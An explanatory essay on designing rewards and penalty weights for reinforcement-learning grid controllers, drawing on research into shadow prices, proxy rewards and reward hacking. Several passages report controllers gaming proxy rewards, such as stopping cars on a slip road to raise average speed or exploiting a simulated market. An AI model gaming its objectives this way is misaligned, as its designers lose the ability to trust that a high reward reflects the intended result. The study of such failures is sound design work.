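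Even then, the forecast describes the best policy, and training may produce a different one. *Model-based Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Separated Proportional-Integral Lagrangian* (2021) states that small penalty weights lead to serious violations, while large ones tend to cause rapid oscillations and frequent violations. A weight above the minimum removes the incentive to break the limit but doesn't ensure that the controller learns to comply.

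### A forecast without a test

There seems to be no published test of the shadow price forecast on trained controllers. Park, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement learning with distance-based incentive/penalty (DIP) updates*, come close in name. They train a controller for a microgrid, a small local network with its own solar panels, generators and battery, and they weight its penalties by shadow prices. But these prices come from a different problem. When the controller proposes a forbidden action $\tilde a$, their method finds the nearest permitted action $x$ by solving

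$$\min_x \|x-\tilde a\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Gx \le h,$$

and deducts $y^\top(G\tilde a - h)$, where $y$ contains the shadow prices of the limits in this problem. They measure how much closer $x$ could get to the proposed action if a limit were looser, and contain no information about money.

The optimality conditions of this problem make the penalty equal to twice the squared distance between the proposed and the permitted action. If the solar plant proposed 4 MW and the method cut this to 2.5 MW, the penalty would be $2 \times 1.5^2 = 4.5$, whether power sold for €50 or €500. The forecast needs the operating shadow price, which would be ten times higher at €500. Park and colleagues report that their penalty trains the controller better than earlier penalties, but this result does not test whether operating shadow prices predict violations.

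Wolgast and Nieße's 2024 trial met most of the requirements for testing this forecast. Its summation rewards used linear penalties, each episode was a single decision with full information, and a conventional solver had already found the optimum for the test cases. The trial also used two penalty weights, one ten times the other. If the forecast is right, a controller should break limits whose shadow prices fall between the two weights when trained with the lower weight, and respect them when trained with the higher one. If it broke limits whose shadow prices were below both weights, those violations would probably be errors.

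### Trying random actions

Wolgast and Nieße also used a simpler method, which needs only a simulator. For each task, they drew 1,000 random states from their SimBench data, applied a random action in each, and recorded the cost and the total size of the violations. They then calculated the correlation between the two, on a scale from −1 to +1.

The correlation was +0.78 in voltage control, where low-cost actions tended to stay within limits, and −0.42 in economic dispatch, where they tended to break them. One likely reason for the negative correlation is that the dispatch task forbids imports from the external grid. A random action that generates too little power costs little but breaks this rule, because the shortfall has to be imported.

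Wolgast and Nieße used these correlations to explain why the summation reward did well in voltage control and the replacement reward did well in dispatch. The summation reward adds cost and compliance together, which gives the controller a consistent signal when both improve together. When they conflict, the controller can trade one for the other, and the replacement reward prevents this by withholding the cost term until every limit is met.

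This explanation is plausible, but two tasks are a weak test of it. The tasks also differed in size, since one had five settings to control and the other had 42. Wolgast's later automated search fits the explanation poorly. Its designs kept more of the cost term after a violation in dispatch (80%) than in voltage control (47%), although the search also varied many other design choices.

If the solar plant's export is drawn at random between 0 and 4 MW, the correlation between cost (counting revenue as negative cost) and excess voltage is about −0.81, which correctly signals a conflict. But the correlation is the same at €50 and €500 per MWh because it ignores scale, and the same for every penalty weight because the calculation doesn't include the penalty. The test can therefore indicate that a penalty is needed, but not how large it should be.

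The correlation can also miss a conflict. On the solar feeder described at the start, the far end was at about 1.06 p.u. when the inverters absorbed no reactive power, which was also the setting with the lowest energy losses. A controller that minimises losses would therefore break a limit of 1.05 p.u. Yet if the reactive power is drawn at random between −0.6 and 0.6, the correlation between losses and excess voltage is about +0.32. Many of the random actions inject reactive power, which raises both losses and voltage. These actions dominate the correlation, although a trained controller would avoid them.

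Differences between states can also distort the result. In a busy hour, losses are high and voltages low almost whatever the controller does, so a sample that mixes busy and quiet hours will tend to show cost and violations rising together. This may account for some of the +0.78 correlation. Trying many actions in each state and calculating a separate correlation for each state would remove the effect.

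### When a correlation breaks down

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this kind of breakdown. They call the reward used in training a *proxy* for the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. A reasonable proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations that an existing *base policy* encounters. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy.

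In one example, a controller drives a few of the cars on a simulated motorway. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy reward is average speed. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. A controller trained on average speed learned to stop its cars on the slip road, which kept the motorway traffic moving fast but stranded the passengers in the stopped cars. Its true reward was about 25 times worse than the base policy's.

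Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their test environments, which also included insulin dosing and pandemic policy but no power grid. Most were already known examples of reward hacking, so the results show that a positive correlation can fail, but not how often.

They also prove a bound on when the correlation can be relied on. Let $r$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. For any new policy that takes only actions the base policy might also take, let $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ be its improvements on the base policy in the two rewards, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Then

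$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge \frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

The $\chi^2$ term measures how far the new policy's behaviour is from the base policy's, and it grows quickly when the new policy concentrates on actions the base policy rarely took.

The bound applies to the random-action test if low cost is the proxy, compliance is the true reward and random actions are the base policy. If a trained voltage controller keeps each of its five settings within a tenth of its range, its actions are 100,000 times more concentrated than random ones, so $\chi^2$ is about 100,000. With a correlation of 0.78, costs would have to improve by about 198 standard deviations before the bound guaranteed any improvement in compliance. No controller could achieve that, so the correlation alone gives no assurance that the controller will comply, although it still may.

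A correlation should be more informative if the sampled actions resemble those the trained controller will take. A designer could sample small variations on the rule that currently runs the grid, then train the new controller to stay close to that rule. Laidlaw and colleagues did something similar by penalising distance from the base policy. In their traffic example, the resulting controller's true reward was about twice as good as the base policy's, although the proxy was still average speed.

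### Two tasks in which the limits hardly mattered

*PowerZooJax* includes a case in which a reasonable expectation based on the reward turned out to be wrong. In the distribution task, which has six flexible loads on a 33-bus feeder, the reward counts only energy losses and omits the voltage band of 0.94 to 1.06 p.u. Pan and colleagues describe the reward and the voltage limits as conflicting, because reducing losses often pushes voltages towards the edges of the band. On that basis, a designer would expect PPO trained on losses alone to break the limits often.

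The results were nearly the opposite. Pan and colleagues tested each method on 250 simulated days and counted one violation for each bus outside the band in each half-hour. The table gives totals calculated from their half-hourly averages.

| Method | Energy lost per day (MWh) | Violations per half-hour | Violations in 250 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.94 | 0.00033 | 4 |
| Sauté PPO | 1.94 | 0.0029 | 35 |
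| SAC | 2.32 | 0.055 | 657 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.41 | 0.017 | 208 |
| Simple voltage rule | 2.86 | 0.070 | 845 |
| No control | 2.89 | 0.207 | 2,480 |

PPO had both the lowest losses and the fewest violations, which the equation for voltage along a line explains. On a feeder that only consumes power, current flowing towards the customers causes losses and lowers the voltage. Cutting demand reduces the current, so losses shrink and low voltages recover. The policy with the lowest losses therefore meets the voltage limits almost all the time, and the limits rarely constrain it. The same reward would conflict with the voltage limits on the solar feeder, where using the inverters to lower the voltage increases losses.

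PPO-Lagrangian had 52 times as many violations as PPO, despite being trained with a voltage constraint. Pan and colleagues suggest that once violations became rare, there was too little information to adjust the multiplier, and the controller settled on a cautious policy that cut and shifted less demand. On this feeder, doing so leaves voltages lower. The two methods also used somewhat different network designs, but that is unlikely to be the main cause. Sauté PPO, which gives the controller its remaining violation budget as an extra observation, used the same design as PPO-Lagrangian and did nearly as well as PPO.

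The low violation count hides another problem with the reward. It did not penalize unserved demand, so PPO cut about 17 MWh of customers' consumption per day to save about 1 MWh of losses. With such a penalty, the controller would cut less and would have to give up some reward to keep voltages up. Adding a penalty unrelated to voltage could therefore make the voltage limits binding.

The distributed-resource task tests the penalty weight more directly. Twelve controllers run four batteries, four solar inverters and four flexible loads on a 141-bus feeder, and all share a reward for low losses. Pan and colleagues trained one version with a voltage penalty of weight 4 and another with a weight of 8. Average losses were 0.1974 MW in both, and neither had a single violation on ordinary test days. (The second version also had half the bonus for random exploration, so the comparison isn't perfectly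 clean.)

The feeder had no violations without any control either, so there was almost nothing to penalise, and doubling the penalty weight from 4 to 8 could change little. A limit that isn't binding has a shadow price of zero, so both weights are more than sufficient. The voltage never rose above 1.000 p.u., even in a test that doubled the solar capacity, so the upper limit was irrelevant throughout. On ordinary days, only the Lagrangian version had a violation, which occurred in one half-hour across 150 simulated days.

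In the test with a narrower voltage band, the two penalty weights again gave matching results, about 4.9 half-hours with violations per day. Neither version had trained on that band, so their advantage over no control came from reducing losses, which also raised the lowest voltages.

In the transmission task, PPO's reward also left out the limits, and PPO overloaded lines in 35.5% of half-hours. On the 33-bus feeder, the same algorithm with the same omission had almost no violations. A designer could not have predicted which task would lead to violations from the two reward functions alone, one for operating cost and one for energy losses. Solving an optimal power flow for each grid, with and without the limits, probably could have shown which one would.

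### General theory of reward hacking

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when a reward is safe to maximise in general. They call a proxy reward and a true reward *hackable* if the two rewards rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Improving the proxy could then make the true result worse.

This condition is very easy to meet. If the set of policies includes all those that choose actions at random, with any probabilities, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy identically or one is the same for every policy. The same holds if the set includes only policies close to the best one. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each situation, so slight changes in the probabilities can move the policy in almost any direction, including one that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

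The solar plant illustrates this at a price of €50 and a weight of 5,000. A policy that always exports 2.4 MW earns €120 an hour. One that exports 2.5 MW but goes to 4 MW in one hour out of a hundred averages €124.25 an hour after penalties, so it has the higher reward although it sometimes breaks the limit. The reward is therefore hackable by this definition, even though maximising it leads to full compliance. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, perhaps too strict, and that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked.

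Checking a finite list of policies gives more useful answers. Suppose the plant can only export a constant 2, 2.5 or 4 MW, and the designer wants compliance first and revenue second. The designer would then rank 2.5 MW first, 2 MW second and 4 MW last. A weight of 5,000 produces the same ranking, with rewards of 125, 100 and 50. A weight of 1,000 raises the reward for 4 MW to 170, which puts it first. A designer could run this check on a small set of switching actions before training, but a large grid has too many possible policies over a whole day to check them all.

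*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition of reward hacking. It proves that, under its assumptions, a policy that maximises the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy on the true reward. For a grid, the value of this guarantee depends on the reference policy. If the reference is the control rule currently in use, and that rule breaks a voltage limit on one day in ten, a new controller could meet the guarantee and still break the limit just as often.

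### More capable controllers

A reward can also appear safe until a stronger algorithm maximises it. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which predates most of the grid benchmarks, studied this by training controllers of different sizes on nine flawed rewards written for four simulated tasks. (This is a different Pan from the lead author of *PowerZooJax*.) With five of the rewards, the true result got worse as the controllers became more capable, and in four of those cases it got worse abruptly.

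One of their tasks was the motorway with the slip road. Small neural networks merged their car into the traffic, while larger ones trained on the same reward stopped it before the junction. Testing only the small networks would have given no warning that larger ones would stop.

Four of the nine rewards had the right goals but the wrong weights, which is the mistake most like setting a grid penalty too low. Only one of these four made the true result worse, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in the wrong place. This is weak evidence that a wrong weight is the milder mistake, because the sample is small and the researchers chose the size of each mistake.

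The simulated reactive power market is a grid example of the same dependence on the algorithm, where TD3 learned to exploit the market and ACKTR did not. If a solver finds that breaking a limit increases the reward but a trained controller complies, the controller may have failed to find the higher-reward action. A later version with a larger network or more training might find it.

### What a designer can establish in advance

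In the 2024 trial, the effects of incentives were easier to predict than what the controllers would learn. The low penalty weight had the effect Wolgast and Nieße expected. They also thought that letting controllers observe voltages and line flows might improve compliance, but it made compliance slightly worse.

For trade-off violations, a designer with a good grid model can work out before training which way a larger weight should push the controller, which limits bind, and roughly the smallest weight that would deter a violation. The last two also depend on the network, prices and demand, so the designer can't work them out from the reward function alone.

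A simple calculation also puts a ceiling on the average violation. Let $C_0$ be the cost of a policy known to comply, $C_{\min}$ the lowest possible cost if the limits did not exist, and $w$ the weight of a linear penalty. Any controller that earns at least as much reward as the compliant policy has an average violation of at most

$$\frac{C_0 - C_{\min}}{w},$$

because its penalties cannot exceed the money it saves. For the solar plant at €50 per MWh, ignoring the limit is worth €75 an hour. A weight of 5,000 gives a ceiling of 0.015 p.u., and a weight of 50,000 gives 0.0015. The ceiling covers errors as well as trade-offs, but the designer has to train the controller to find out whether it earns enough reward for the ceiling to apply.

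In Osei's simple cleaning-robot world, the increase in the sensor's score over any episode exactly equals the amount of dirt the robot delivers to the bin plus the amount it hides or fails to deliver. Osei proves this from the definitions, so it holds for every policy, including one that delivers all the dirt and one that hides it all. The equation therefore can't be used to predict which of these policies training will produce.

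How often a controller breaks limits depends heavily on the algorithm. On the 33-bus feeder, PPO and SAC had the same reward and observations, but PPO had 4 violations and SAC had 657. SAC's losses were also higher, so its violations were errors that comparing weights with shadow prices would not have revealed. The size and location of such errors also depend on the training data, because a controller is more likely to fail in conditions it has rarely met.

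Comparing penalty weights with shadow prices would miss loophole violations. In a market, the operator might pay someone more to relieve a line with a high shadow price, so causing an overload there could be profitable. To forecast that behaviour, a designer would have to include the market's payment rules in the model and solve for the most profitable strategy.

On a small network, training a controller may be quicker than carefully forecasting its violations. *PowerZooJax* trains PPO on the 33-bus feeder in 32 seconds and on the 118-bus transmission network in under nine minutes, so a designer can try several rewards and count the violations. Solver forecasts are probably most useful for situations that are rare in the test data, such as a price spike on a sunny day, because even a long simulation may include too few of them to show that the penalty is too low.
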